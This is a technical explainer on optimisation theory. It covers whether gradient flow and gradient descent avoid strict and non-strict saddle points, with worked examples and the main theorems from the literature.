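# Does gradient flow escape saddle points, and what do escape results guarantee?

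## What are gradient flow, saddle points and escape?

Most neural networks are trained with gradient descent. A loss function f measures how badly a model fits its training data when its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, are set to θ. Gradient descent tries to make f(θ) small by repeatedly stepping downhill. A saddle point is a place where the slope is zero but there is lower ground right next to it, like the top of a mountain pass. A method that only follows the slope could in principle stop there, and escape results are theorems about when it does not.

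A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, gives a simple example. It turns an input x into w₁w₂x and should output 1 when x = 1. With squared error, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, found that this small model reproduced the features they saw when they plotted the losses of much larger networks.

Gradient descent starts at some θ₀, usually a random one, and computes the gradient ∇f, the vector of slopes in each parameter. It then moves a little way against it:

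θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇f(θₖ)

The number η is the step size. Shrink η towards zero while taking proportionally more steps, and the jagged path settles onto a smooth curve θ(t) that solves

θ'(t) = −∇f(θ(t))

That curve is gradient flow. In numerical analysis, gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the gradient flow equation on a computer.

Theorists like the flow because it follows a differential equation, which lets them use a century of work on such equations. The loss also never rises along the flow, whereas it can rise under gradient descent with large steps. By the chain rule, the loss along the curve changes at the rate −‖∇f(θ(t))‖², so it falls except where the gradient is zero.

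Gradient flow is an idealisation, and it need not exist for all time. On f(y) = −y⁴/4, for example, a flow that starts at y = 1 reaches infinity at t = ½. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that over any fixed length of time, a small enough step size keeps gradient descent within any chosen distance of the flow. But where the loss curves downwards, the step size that guarantees this can shrink exponentially as the length of time grows. So a theorem about where the flow ends up as t goes to infinity does not automatically hold for gradient descent.

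### Kinds of stationary point

A stationary point, also called a critical point, is one where the gradient is zero, such as y = 0 for f(y) = y². A gradient flow that starts there never moves. The function's shape near a stationary point depends mostly on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. For x² − y² at the origin, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the surface curves up along x and down along y.

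A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and a global minimum has no lower point anywhere. The function y⁴/4 − y²/2 + y/10 has local minima near y = −1.05 and y = 0.95, and only the one near −1.05 is global. Some functions have no minimum. The values of e^(−y) get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it, so 0 is the function's infimum, or greatest lower bound, but not its minimum.

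A strict saddle is a stationary point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The two-weight network has one at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and increasing both weights together lowers the loss. A non-strict saddle has lower points arbitrarily close to it but no negative eigenvalue. Adding a third weight to the toy network produces one. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, use the function ½(xyz − 1)² as an example. At the origin every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian does not show a way down, but increasing all three weights by a small amount s lowers the loss by about s³. Deep networks with small initial weights start near non-strict saddles, so the distinction matters in practice.

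Achour and colleagues do not count a local maximum as a saddle, but Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, include local maximisers among the strict saddles. The wider definition is more convenient here because the proofs require only a negative eigenvalue. Under this definition, y = 0 is a strict saddle of −y².

A loss has the strict saddle property if every stationary point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) analyses the loss ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖² for approximating a symmetric matrix M by a matrix of rank one. If M is the 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, the loss has five stationary points: two global minima, two saddles with one negative eigenvalue each, and a local maximum at the origin. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge,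 Huang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the property for functions of this sort, with the added requirement that every local minimum curve strictly upwards in all directions. Even the two-weight network does not meet this requirement, because its minima form a curve, w₁w₂ = 1, along which the loss is flat.

### A worked example

The function

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

shows nearly everything. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, borrowed it from a textbook by Yurii Nesterov to explain why saddles rarely trap gradient descent. Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), which is zero at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. At the origin these are 1 and −1, a strict saddle at height 0. At (0, ±1) they are 1 and 2, so both points are minima, each at height −¼.

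The flow splits into two separate equations, x' = −x and y' = y − y³. The first gives

x(t) = x₀e^(−t)

For the second, set u = 1/y². Then u' = 2 − 2u, which is linear, and solving it and converting back gives

y(t) = y₀ / √(y₀² + (1 − y₀²)e^(−2t))

If y₀ = 0, then y stays at 0 while x shrinks, and the flow converges to the saddle. Otherwise, the exponential decays to 0 and y tends to y₀/|y₀|, which is 1 for positive y₀ and −1 for negative y₀. The stable set of a stationary point is the set of starting points from which the flow converges to it. The saddle's stable set is the x-axis, and the stable set of (0, 1) is the half-plane y > 0.

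A line has no area, so the flow reaches a minimum from almost every starting point, meaning all of them except a set of volume zero. A start drawn at random from any density on the plane lies on the x-axis with probability zero. That is a weaker assurance than it may sound, because a start can lie very near the axis. Suppose the flow begins at (1, 10⁻⁶):

| t | y | loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
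| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.022 | −0.0002 |
| 14 | 0.77 | −0.21 |
| 18 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

The loss quickly drops to almost zero and stays within 0.001 of zero from about t = 3 to t = 10.7. Around t = 6.9 the gradient norm is down to 0.0014, so anyone who stopped when the gradient became small would wrongly stop near the saddle. The trajectory leaves the saddle at about t = 14 because y grows like y₀eᵗ while it is small and ln(10⁶) is 13.8. Starting ten times closer to the axis delays escape by another 2.3 units of time, so no single time limit is long enough for all the starting points that escape.

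"Escape" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the flow does not converge to the saddle, or that it leaves the saddle's neighbourhood within a reasonable time.

Gradient descent behaves much the same on this function. With η = 0.1, a tiny y grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and takes roughly 145 steps to move away from the saddle. Lee and colleagues give the x-axis as the saddle's entire stable set for gradient descent as well, which is not quite right. At this step size, any start with y₀ = √11 lands on the axis after one step. The flow cannot reach the axis from a point off it in finite time, because solution curves never merge. The extra starting points form curves with zero area, so the conclusion about random starts still holds.

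The example is also coercive, meaning that f tends to infinity whenever the parameters do, in any direction. Since the loss never rises along the flow, a coercive loss keeps the flow in a bounded region. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2016 that losses are coercive in most machine-learning applications. That seems too generous, since even the two-weight network has zero loss wherever w₁w₂ = 1, including points arbitrarily far from the origin, such as w₁ = 1000, w₂ = 0.001.

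### Why saddles came to look like the main obstacle

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers trained small networks that often converged badly, and many blamed poor local minima and moved to methods with convex losses. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that this worry was misplaced for large models. They drew on work in statistical physics about random functions of N variables. A local minimum needs all N curvatures to be positive, which in a random function becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows, except at values close to the global minimum. Nearly all stationary points with high loss should then be saddles, surrounded by plateaus that look like local minima to anyone watching the loss. They tested this on small networks trained on shrunken images and found that stationary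 points with higher error had a larger share of negative curvatures. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by mapping a simplified network onto a physical model of disordered magnets, though they conceded that some of their assumptions were possibly unrealistic. In 2015, Ge and colleagues described saddles as the main bottleneck in many problems related to deep learning.

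Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed at the time. They measured the loss along the straight line from the initial parameters to the trained ones and found no serious obstacle in any of seven models. They suspected that the real difficulties were poor conditioning (curvature that differs greatly between directions) and noisy gradients. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) later repeated the test and reproduced this result only on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits. On larger image tasks, the loss stayed flat along the line until close to the trained solution. Neither result settles much about saddles, because training does not follow that line.

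Better evidence comes from networks with small initial weights, where the loss curve alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops as training passes from one saddle to the next. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), this pattern has been proved for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but not for the whole course of training in deeper networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) points out that the usual convergence statements don't account for the time spent on these plateaus. Training time is finite, so the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned when training stops.

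### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Gradient descent escapes saddle points" often stands in for a chain of four statements:

1. The flow does not end at a saddle.
2. The flow converges to some point.
3. That point is a local minimum.
4. That local minimum is global.

In the worked example, all four are true for every starting point off the x-axis. Small changes to the function can make some of them false while others remain true.

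Without the quartic term, the loss is x²/2 − y²/2. The flow still avoids the saddle from any start off the x-axis, but now y = y₀eᵗ, so the flow diverges and the loss falls without limit. Lee and colleagues noted that their theorem is trivially true when the limit does not exist, and their main result guarantees convergence to a local minimiser "or negative infinity". A flow can also run off to infinity while its loss levels out above the infimum, which is worse because the loss curve then looks like ordinary convergence.

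Gradient flow can also converge to a point that is not a local minimum. For the loss x²/2 + y³/3, the y-coordinate follows y' = −y², and the flow converges slowly to the origin from every start with y₀ > 0. The origin is not a local minimum, because the loss is zero there and negative just below it. It is a non-strict saddle whose stable set is half the plane. This doesn't contradict theorems about strict saddles, because the function has none.

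Avoiding saddle points does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum. Adding y/10 to the loss in the worked example moves the saddle to about y = 0.1. Gradient flow from any start with a larger y then converges to a local minimum with loss −0.15, while the other minimum has loss −0.35.

The escape theorems prove only that the flow does not end at a saddle. The standard versions cover only strict saddles, and show that the starting points from which the flow converges to one have total volume zero. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) proves that the limit point, if it exists, has zero gradient and a Hessian with no negative eigenvalue. The function y³ meets both conditions at y = 0, which is not even a local minimum.

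Proving convergence to a global minimum also requires proving each of the other statements separately. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) does this for a model with two neurons. It shows that from almost every start, the flow exists for all time, keeps both weight vectors away from zero and has a limit. It also shows that every stationary point in the relevant region, apart from the intended solutions, is a strict saddle. It then uses the escape theorem to exclude the starts that lead to those saddles. From the remaining starts, the flow converges to the target weights in one order or the other.

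## Why does a randomly started flow almost never end at a strict saddle?

In the worked example, a formula for the solution showed that the flow reaches the saddle only if it starts on the x-axis. Most losses have no such formula, so the general proof instead has three steps: solve the quadratic case exactly, show that the flow near any strict saddle behaves much like a quadratic's, and trace the flow backwards to see how much of the whole space leads to the saddle. These steps use results from dynamical systems theory that were published by the late 1980s.

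### Quadratics

Take the loss f(θ) = ½θᵀHθ, where H is a symmetric matrix, and choose coordinates along the eigenvectors of H. The flow splits into one equation per coordinate, θᵢ' = −λᵢθᵢ, with the solution

θᵢ(t) = θᵢ(0)e^(−λᵢt)

Coordinates with positive curvature decay to zero, coordinates with zero curvature never move, and coordinates with negative curvature grow exponentially. The flow therefore converges to the origin only if every coordinate with λᵢ ≤ 0 starts at exactly zero. A single negative eigenvalue makes the stable set a lower-dimensional subspace, like a line in a plane, so it has no volume. Even if 999,999 of a million coordinates have positive curvature and only one has negative curvature, the stable set has 999,999 dimensions and a random start misses it with probability one.

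Gradient descent multiplies each coordinate by 1 − ηλᵢ at every step, and a negative λᵢ makes this factor larger than 1 whatever the step size. Lee and colleagues compare this to power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. A random vector almost surely has some component along that eigenvector, and the multiplication amplifies it.

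### Close to a general strict saddle

For a general loss, let φ be the map that takes each point to where the flow carries it after one unit of time. A saddle θ* is a fixed point of φ. Near θ*, φ approximately multiplies the displacement from θ* by the matrix e^(−H), where H is the Hessian at θ*. Displacement along a direction of curvature λ is multiplied by about e^(−λ), which is greater than 1 when λ is negative.

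The center-stable manifold theorem gives a small ball B around the fixed point θ* and a surface W through θ* that contains every point that stays in B forever under repeated application of φ. The dimension of W is the number of factors whose size is below 1 (the "stable" ones) or exactly 1 (the "center" ones). At a strict saddle at least one factor exceeds 1, so W has fewer dimensions than the whole space and therefore has zero volume.

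The idea behind the theorem is to track how the difference between two points changes under φ. The coordinates near θ* split into the expanding ones, with factors above 1, and the rest. If two points in B differ mostly along the expanding coordinates, applying φ stretches that part of the difference by some fixed factor above 1 and barely lengthens the rest, so the new difference also lies mostly along the expanding coordinates. With repeated applications the gap grows exponentially, until at least one of the points leaves B. Two points that both stay in B forever therefore can't differ mostly along the expanding coordinates. So for each choice of the other coordinates, at most one point stays, and all the points that stay form a thin sheet.

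W contains every trajectory that stays in B, including any that converges to a different stationary point nearby. This matters when saddles are not isolated.

### From the neighbourhood to the whole space

A random start need not be near the saddle. But if the flow converges to θ*, then for some whole number k it stays in B and lies on W from time k onward. The set φ⁻ᵏ(W) consists of the points that φ carries into W in k applications, so the stable set lies inside the union of these sets over k = 0, 1, 2, …. A countable union of sets with zero volume has zero volume, so it is enough to show that each φ⁻ᵏ(W) has zero volume.

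A map can flatten a whole region onto a surface, as (x, y) → (0, y) flattens the plane onto a line. If φ flattened some region onto W, every start in that region would go to the saddle. So the thinness of W is not enough to show that almost no starts go there.

A gradient flow can't flatten anything. Solution curves never merge, so running the flow backwards undoes φ. The flow also changes volume at a known rate. By Liouville's formula, a small volume around the moving point θ(t) grows at the relative rate −tr ∇²f(θ(t)), which is minus the sum of the curvatures there. After time T its size has changed by the factor

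exp(−∫₀ᵀ tr ∇²f(θ(t)) dt)

The flow scales volume by an exponential factor, which is never zero. In the worked example, the curvatures add up to 3y², so the flow shrinks areas everywhere off the x-axis. In one unit of time it squeezes the entire plane into the strip |y| < 1.08, but every region that had positive area still does. Since W has no volume, φ⁻ᵏ(W) has none either, and neither does the stable set.

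This argument involves no step size because a flow has none. It works for any time T > 0, not just one unit, because the time-T map is always invertible and a negative curvature λ always gives a factor e^(−λT) above 1. Gradient descent replaces e^(−ηλ) with its first-order approximation, 1 − ηλ, which is zero when η = 1/λ. A step of this size flattens the direction with curvature λ. Most later work on the theorem has addressed this possibility.

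### The 2016 theorem

Lee and colleagues ruled out flattening by keeping the step short. Their Theorem 4.1 has these hypotheses:

- f is C², meaning that its second derivatives exist and are continuous.
- The gradient has a Lipschitz constant L, so that ‖∇f(a) − ∇f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all points a and b. For a C² function, this means that no curvature anywhere exceeds L in size.
- θ* is a strict saddle, and the step size satisfies 0 < η < 1/L.
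- The start θ₀ comes from a probability distribution with a density.

The conclusion is that the probability of θₖ converging to θ* is zero.

The proof above also works with the step map g(θ) = θ − η∇f(θ) in place of φ, once we show that g is invertible. If g sent two different points a and b to the same place, then a − b would equal η(∇f(a) − ∇f(b)), whose length is at most ηL‖a − b‖. This is impossible because ηL < 1. For any target z, the function ½‖θ − z‖² − ηf(θ) has exactly one minimiser, because the quadratic term has curvature 1 in every direction and ηf can cancel at most ηL of it. The gradient θ − z − η∇f(θ) is zero at the minimiser, so g sends the minimiser to z.

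The theorem is trivially true when the iterates have no limit (Remark 4.3 in the paper). The paper also assumes that there are only countably many strict saddles, so that it can rule them all out at once.

### Lines of saddles and unbounded curvature

The countability condition arises because Theorem 4.1 deals with one saddle at a time. A union of countably many sets with zero volume has zero volume, but a union of uncountably many may not. For example, a square is a union of single points. Isolated saddles are always countable, but symmetric losses often have whole curves of saddles, because a symmetry such as doubling one weight and halving another can map one stationary point to another without changing the loss.

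Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed the condition with a covering argument. The center-stable manifold theorem gives every strict saddle its own ball B. By Lindelöf's lemma, countably many of these balls cover all the strict saddles, however many there are. If descent converges to any strict saddle, it eventually stays inside one of the chosen balls, and therefore on that ball's surface W, even if the ball is centred on a different saddle. Pulling these countably many surfaces back through countably many steps gives a set of starting points with no volume.

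Their example is f(x, y, z) = 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, which has a line of strict saddles at (½, w, 1 − w), each with curvatures 2√2, 0 and −2√2. Since f equals (2x − 1)(y + z − 1) − 1, the flow is easy to solve, and the starting points from which it converges to a saddle form the plane y + z − 1 = √2(x − ½). Each saddle attracts a single line of starting points, and these uncountably many lines fill the plane, which has zero volume in three dimensions.

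The global Lipschitz condition was just as restrictive. Even a cubic polynomial has unbounded curvature. The worked example does too, since its curvature in y is 3y² − 1, so the 2016 theorem didn't strictly apply to the example in its own paper. Panageas and Piliouras need the bound only on an open convex region that descent never leaves. For the worked example they chose the rectangle |x| < 1, |y| < 2, where no curvature exceeds 11, and a step size of 1/12. One step from a point in the rectangle takes y to (13y − y³)/12, which is at most 1.5 in absolute value, so the iterates stay inside. The rectangle also excludes the starts off the x-axis that land on it after one step. At this step size, the nearest ones have |y| = √13, about 3.6.

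Their theorem puts no limit on how long gradient descent can spend near a saddle, so their conclusion that saddles are "of little concern" in practice goes too far.

### Continuous time and curved spaces

*Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019) proves the theorem for gradient flow. If f is C² and the flow from every starting point exists for all future time, then the set of starting points from which the flow converges to any strict saddle has volume zero. The theorem doesn't involve a Lipschitz constant or a step size. The proof samples the flow at times T, 2T, 3T and so on. These samples are the iterates of the time-T map, and they converge to a saddle whenever the flow does, so the discrete theorem applies.

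The proof takes T = 1/n and lets n grow, because for small T the derivative of the time-T map at the saddle is close to I − TH, which has an eigenvalue above 1. But the derivative is exactly e^(−TH), which has an eigenvalue above 1 for every T > 0, so a single T would be enough.

Assuming that the flow exists for all time is a mild restriction, because a flow that reaches infinity in finite time has not converged to a saddle. The proof also works without this assumption if it considers only the starting points whose flow exists until time T, which form an open set.

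Bah and colleagues proved the result on manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the surface of a sphere. They needed this generality for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity in between. If the initial matrices satisfy a balance condition, the product of all the matrices itself follows a gradient flow on the manifold of matrices of a fixed rank.

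### Steps longer than 1/L

For gradient descent, the bound η < 1/L could have been an artefact of the proof. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, showed that the theorem can fail at η = 1/L exactly. Their counterexample is

f(x, y) = y²/4 − q(y)x²

where q is a smooth function equal to 1 for y ≤ 10 and −1 for y ≥ 30. The only stationary point is the origin, a strict saddle with curvatures −2 and ½. Far above it, where y ≥ 30, the curvature in x is +2, which is the largest in a suitable region. With η = ½, one step from there takes x to x − ½ · 2x = 0. The iterate is now on the y-axis, where each further step multiplies y by ¾, and it slides into the saddle. Every start in a whole region fails.

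The flow from the same starts does escape unless x is initially zero. While y is above 30, x shrinks like e^(−2t) but never reaches zero, and once y falls below 10, x grows like e^(2t).

The failure in this example happens far from the saddle and requires a whole region of points where some curvature equals 1/η. Schaeffer and McCalla proved that this is the only obstacle for step sizes up to 2/L. As before, f must be C² on a convex region that descent never leaves. If the points where the Hessian has an eigenvalue of exactly 1/η have total volume zero and include no saddle, then descent from a random start in the region converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. The limit of 2/L is natural because descent with larger steps fails to converge even on a convex quadratic.

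With a step size above 1/L, the step map can fold space, so that several starts land on the same point, but the argument still holds. Away from the folds, countably many small patches cover the space, and the map is invertible on each one, so a set without volume has a preimage without volume there. In the worked example at η = 0.1, one step takes y to 1.1y − 0.1y³, which folds the plane along the two lines y = ±1.91. This folding lets a start at y = √11 land on the x-axis, but the starts that do so form only curves, which have no area.

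Negative curvature never causes flattening, because 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 when λ is negative. Schaeffer and McCalla showed that the largest positive curvature can therefore replace L, however strongly the loss curves downwards elsewhere.

### Almost every step size

The condition on eigenvalues equal to 1/η is hard to check for a complicated loss. Andreea-Alexandra Musat and Nicolas Boumal proved in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (last revised September 2026) that the main part of this condition holds automatically for almost every η, and that the part about saddles is unnecessary.

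Their proof uses the Luzin N⁻¹ property. A map g has this property if the preimage of every set of volume zero has volume zero, or in other words if g never flattens a region that has volume onto a set that has none. This is exactly what the backwards step in the proof requires. For a map with a continuous derivative, the property holds if and only if the derivative is invertible at almost every point. The exceptions can include the saddles themselves, provided one uses a version of the center-stable manifold theorem from 1977 that doesn't assume an inverse near the fixed point. (The stretching argument above doesn't use one either.)

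Musat and Boumal then show that for any C² loss and almost every η > 0, gradient descent converges to a strict saddle only from a set of starts with volume zero. The argument is short:

1. Fix a point θ. The determinant of I − η∇²f(θ) is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it has only finitely many roots.
2. Consider all pairs (θ, η) for which the determinant is zero. For each θ there are finitely many bad values of η, so the set of bad pairs has zero volume.
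3. By Fubini's theorem, a set of pairs with zero volume also has zero volume when sliced the other way. For almost every η, then, the points θ with a zero determinant have zero volume, and the step map has the Luzin property.

The result doesn't involve a Lipschitz constant, but "almost every step size" can't be strengthened to "every step size". One counterexample is a smooth function equal to (x² − y²)/2 inside the unit circle and (x² + y²)/2 outside the circle of radius 2. With η = 1, a single step from any point outside the larger circle lands exactly on the origin, which is a strict saddle. With η = 0.99, a step from a point at distance 50 lands at distance 0.5. From there the y-coordinate, if nonzero, nearly doubles with each step until the iterate leaves the unit circle.

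The Luzin property is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding strict saddles from almost every starting point. In the worked example it fails only at η = 1, where one step sends every x to zero and so maps the plane onto a line. The y-coordinate then follows y → 2y − y³, which converges to 0 only from countably many values of y. The starting points that converge to the saddle therefore form countably many horizontal lines, which have zero total area.

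A computer can represent only finitely many step sizes, and a finite set has length zero, so any particular one, such as 0.1, could be an exception to the theorem. To rule that out, one would have to check the determinant for the loss in question. Avoiding saddles is also less useful when the steps are large, because descent can then avoid minima too. Panageas and Piliouras showed that if the largest curvature at every local minimum is above some γ, then from almost every start, descent with η ≥ 2/γ doesn't converge to a local minimum. Each step near such a minimum overshoots by more than the last. In the worked example, this happens for any step size above 1.

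### Line search

Many optimisers choose each step size as they go. A backtracking line search starts with a large step size η = η̄ and repeatedly multiplies η by a fraction τ until the loss falls by at least a set proportion of η‖∇f‖². In 2016 Lee and colleagues warned that methods with a precise line search might still get stuck at stationary points. Schaeffer and McCalla could handle a schedule that changes the step size a finite number of times, but only if the schedule is the same for every starting point. With a line search, the step size depends on the current point, and a tiny change in that point can switch it to a different value. The resulting map is discontinuous, so the center-stable manifold theorem doesn't apply to it.

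Musat and Boumal changed the search so that it begins from the last accepted step, rather than from η̄, when the gradient norm is below a threshold ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the iterates converge to a strict saddle. Close to it the gradient is small, so the step can only stay the same or shrink. It can't shrink forever, because the curvature near the saddle is bounded and the search accepts any sufficiently short step. So the step size eventually stops changing, and from then on the method is gradient descent with a constant step, for which the starting points that lead to a strict saddle have zero volume.

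The proof then traces the run back to its start. Every earlier step used one of the sizes η̄, τη̄, τ²η̄ and so on. There are only countably many of these sizes, and for almost every η̄ all the corresponding step maps have the Luzin property. So for any set of zero volume, the starting points that some finite sequence of these maps sends into it also form a set of zero volume. The modified search therefore avoids strict saddles for almost every η̄.

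The proof doesn't cover the standard line search, which restarts from η̄ at every step. The step sizes it accepts could keep changing as the iterates approach a saddle, and then there would be no single map to analyse.

### Why the Hessian has to be continuous

All of these theorems assume that the loss is C². The stretching argument needs the map's derivative to be nearly constant across the ball B, and since the derivative of the step map is I − η∇²f, the Hessian must exist and vary continuously. A continuous gradient (C¹) is not enough. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, built a counterexample from the function

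f(x, y) = (|x| + |y|)² − 2x²

This equals −x² along the x-axis and y² along the y-axis, and it has kinks on both axes. To remove the kinks, they took its Moreau envelope, a standard smoothing that replaces f(p) with the minimum over all points q of f(q) + ‖q − p‖²/(2μ). The envelope has a continuous gradient. For μ = 1/8, working out the minimum gives

- 4x² + 0.8y² in the wedge |x| ≤ |y|/5, around the y-axis
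- 4y² − (4/3)x² in the wedge |y| ≤ |x|/3, around the x-axis

The origin is not a local minimum, because the function falls along the x-axis with a curvature of −8/3. Yet in the wedge around the y-axis, the flow follows x' = −8x and y' = −1.6y. Since x shrinks faster than y, the flow never leaves this wedge and converges to the origin from every start in it, which is about an eighth of the plane. The function's curvatures differ between the wedges right up to the origin, so it has no Hessian there and the stretching argument doesn't apply. Losses of networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), also have kinks, so the C² theorems don't apply to them directly.

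Davis and Drusvyatskiy describe their example as highly unstable, because adding almost any small linear term to the original function destroys the effect. Similarly, if f is C², then f(θ) − v·θ has the strict saddle property for almost every vector v. Its stationary points are the points where ∇f = v, and by Sard's theorem, for almost every v the Hessian is invertible at all of them. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, either it has a negative eigenvalue or the point is a local minimum.

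In that sense the property is typical, but Davis and Drusvyatskiy caution that one still has to verify it in concrete cases. Deep network losses show why. Almost any tilt would remove the non-strict saddle in the three-weight network, but training uses the loss without the tilt.

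## What if the saddle is not strict?

The proof in the last section relies on a direction that the flow stretches, and a non-strict saddle may not have one. The simplest case is f(x) = x³, whose second derivative is zero at 0. The flow x' = −3x² has the solution

x(t) = x₀/(1 + 3x₀t)

From any x₀ > 0, the flow converges to 0 and never crosses it, even though the loss decreases without bound for x < 0. The saddle's stable set includes half the line, so if x₀ is drawn from a normal distribution centred at 0, the flow converges to the saddle with probability ½.

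Adding a second weight doesn't always help gradient flow escape, as we saw with x²/2 + y³/3 in the first section. Taking finite steps doesn't always help either. Gradient descent on x³ sends x to x(1 − 3ηx), so if η ≤ 1/3 and x starts between 0 and 1, it shrinks towards 0 without crossing it. Musat and Boumal use this example in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* to show that their theorem can't cover every non-strict saddle.

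But gradient flow converges to many non-strict saddles from only a measure-zero set of starting points. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) plots the "monkey saddle", y³ − 3x²y, which has three valleys running down from the origin and three ridges running up. Its Hessian at the origin is zero, as it is for x³, but the flow converges to the origin only from the crests of the ridges. A test that distinguishes these two functions therefore has to use higher derivatives.

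### Zooming in on the saddle

Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, whose three-weight example appeared in the first section, built such a test. They place the saddle at the origin and subtract a constant to make the loss there zero. The first non-zero part of the Taylor expansion is then a polynomial P whose terms all have the same degree k. Close to the saddle, the loss is P plus something much smaller.

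Now write θ = ru, where r is the distance from the saddle and u is a unit vector giving the direction. Let p be the restriction of P to the unit sphere. If we ignore the smaller terms, the flow becomes

r' = −k rᵏ⁻¹ p(u)

u' = −rᵏ⁻² ∇p(u)

where ∇p is the slope of p along the sphere. When k is above 2, both speeds vanish quickly as r shrinks, which is why the linear approximation shows no movement at all. But both equations contain the factor rᵏ⁻². Dividing by it changes how fast the flow travels but not the path it takes:

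r' = −k p(u) r

u' = −∇p(u)

These equations still make sense at r = 0, where the saddle, originally a single point, becomes a sphere of directions. The flow on that sphere is the gradient flow of p. Mathematicians call this construction a blow-up.

The rescaled flow has a rest point at r = 0 for each stationary direction u*, meaning a direction with ∇p(u*) = 0. Near this point, r grows at the rate −k p(u*), and small changes of direction grow at rates equal to minus the curvatures of p. The neglected terms don't alter these rates. If p(u*) is negative, the loss falls along u* and r grows. If p(u*) is zero or positive, r does not grow at first order, and the flow can be unstable only through changes of direction, which requires p to curve downwards in some direction at u*.

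A saddle is *weakly strict* if p has negative curvature at every stationary direction where p ≥ 0. It is *tamed* if p has only finitely many stationary directions. When k = 2, the stationary directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the saddle is weakly strict exactly when the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

The theorem applies to smooth losses, those with derivatives of every order. It states that every tamed weakly strict saddle has a ball around it in which almost no flow stays forever. The proof runs as follows:

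1. Suppose a flow stays close to the saddle. Its direction u nearly follows the gradient flow of p, so p(u) keeps falling unless u is near a stationary direction. As there are finitely many of these, u eventually stays near just one of them.
2. That stationary direction gives an unstable rest point of the rescaled flow. By the center-stable manifold theorem, the points that stay near it forever have zero volume.
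3. Tracing this set backwards through countably many time steps gives another set of zero volume, since the rescaled flow is invertible too. Polar coordinates carry it back to the original space, where it still has no volume.

A flow that converges to the saddle eventually stays inside the ball, so the saddle's stable set has zero volume. Each saddle has its own ball, so the covering argument from the last section shows that the stable sets of any number of these saddles together have zero volume. So if every stationary point of a smooth loss is a local minimum, a strict saddle or a tamed weakly strict saddle, then almost every flow that converges does so to a local minimum.

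For x³, the "sphere" is just the two points 1 and −1. At 1, p = 1 and there is no sideways direction in which to escape, so the test fails. This is correct, because gradient flow from any x > 0 converges to 0.

### Three weights

The loss ½(xyz − 1)² expands to ½ − xyz + ½x²y²z², so P = −xyz. A direction on the sphere is stationary when (yz, xz, xy) is a multiple of (x, y, z). Either two of the coordinates are zero or all three have the same size, which gives 14 directions:

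| Directions | Number | p | Curvatures of p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| along an axis, such as (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 1 and −1 | unstable sideways |
| diagonal with xyz > 0 | 4 | −0.19 | not needed | r grows |
| diagonal with xyz < 0 | 4 | 0.19 | both −1.15 | unstable sideways |

Every direction passes, so the origin is tamed and weakly strict, and gradient flow escapes it from almost every starting point. The other saddles are the nonzero points on the three axes. Near (a, 0, 0) the loss is approximately ½ − ayz, which has curvatures a and −a, so these saddles are strict. All other stationary points satisfy xyz = 1 and have zero loss.

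A more elementary argument gives the stable set exactly. Along the flow, x², y² and z² all change at the same rate, 2xyz(1 − xyz), so the differences between them stay constant. These differences are zero at the origin, so the flow can converge to it only from points where |x| = |y| = |z|. From such a point, the flow converges to a minimum if xyz is positive and to the origin if xyz is negative. The stable set is therefore the origin and the four rays where |x| = |y| = |z| and xyz < 0.

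For example, the flow converges to the saddle if it starts at (−1, −1, −1). If it starts at (−1, −1, −0.9) instead, the last weight reaches zero while the other two are still at −0.44. The last weight then turns positive, and the flow ends at about (−1.03, −1.03, 0.94), where the loss is zero.

### Saddles the test cannot settle

The blow-up test gives a sufficient condition, and it can miss harmless saddles in several ways.

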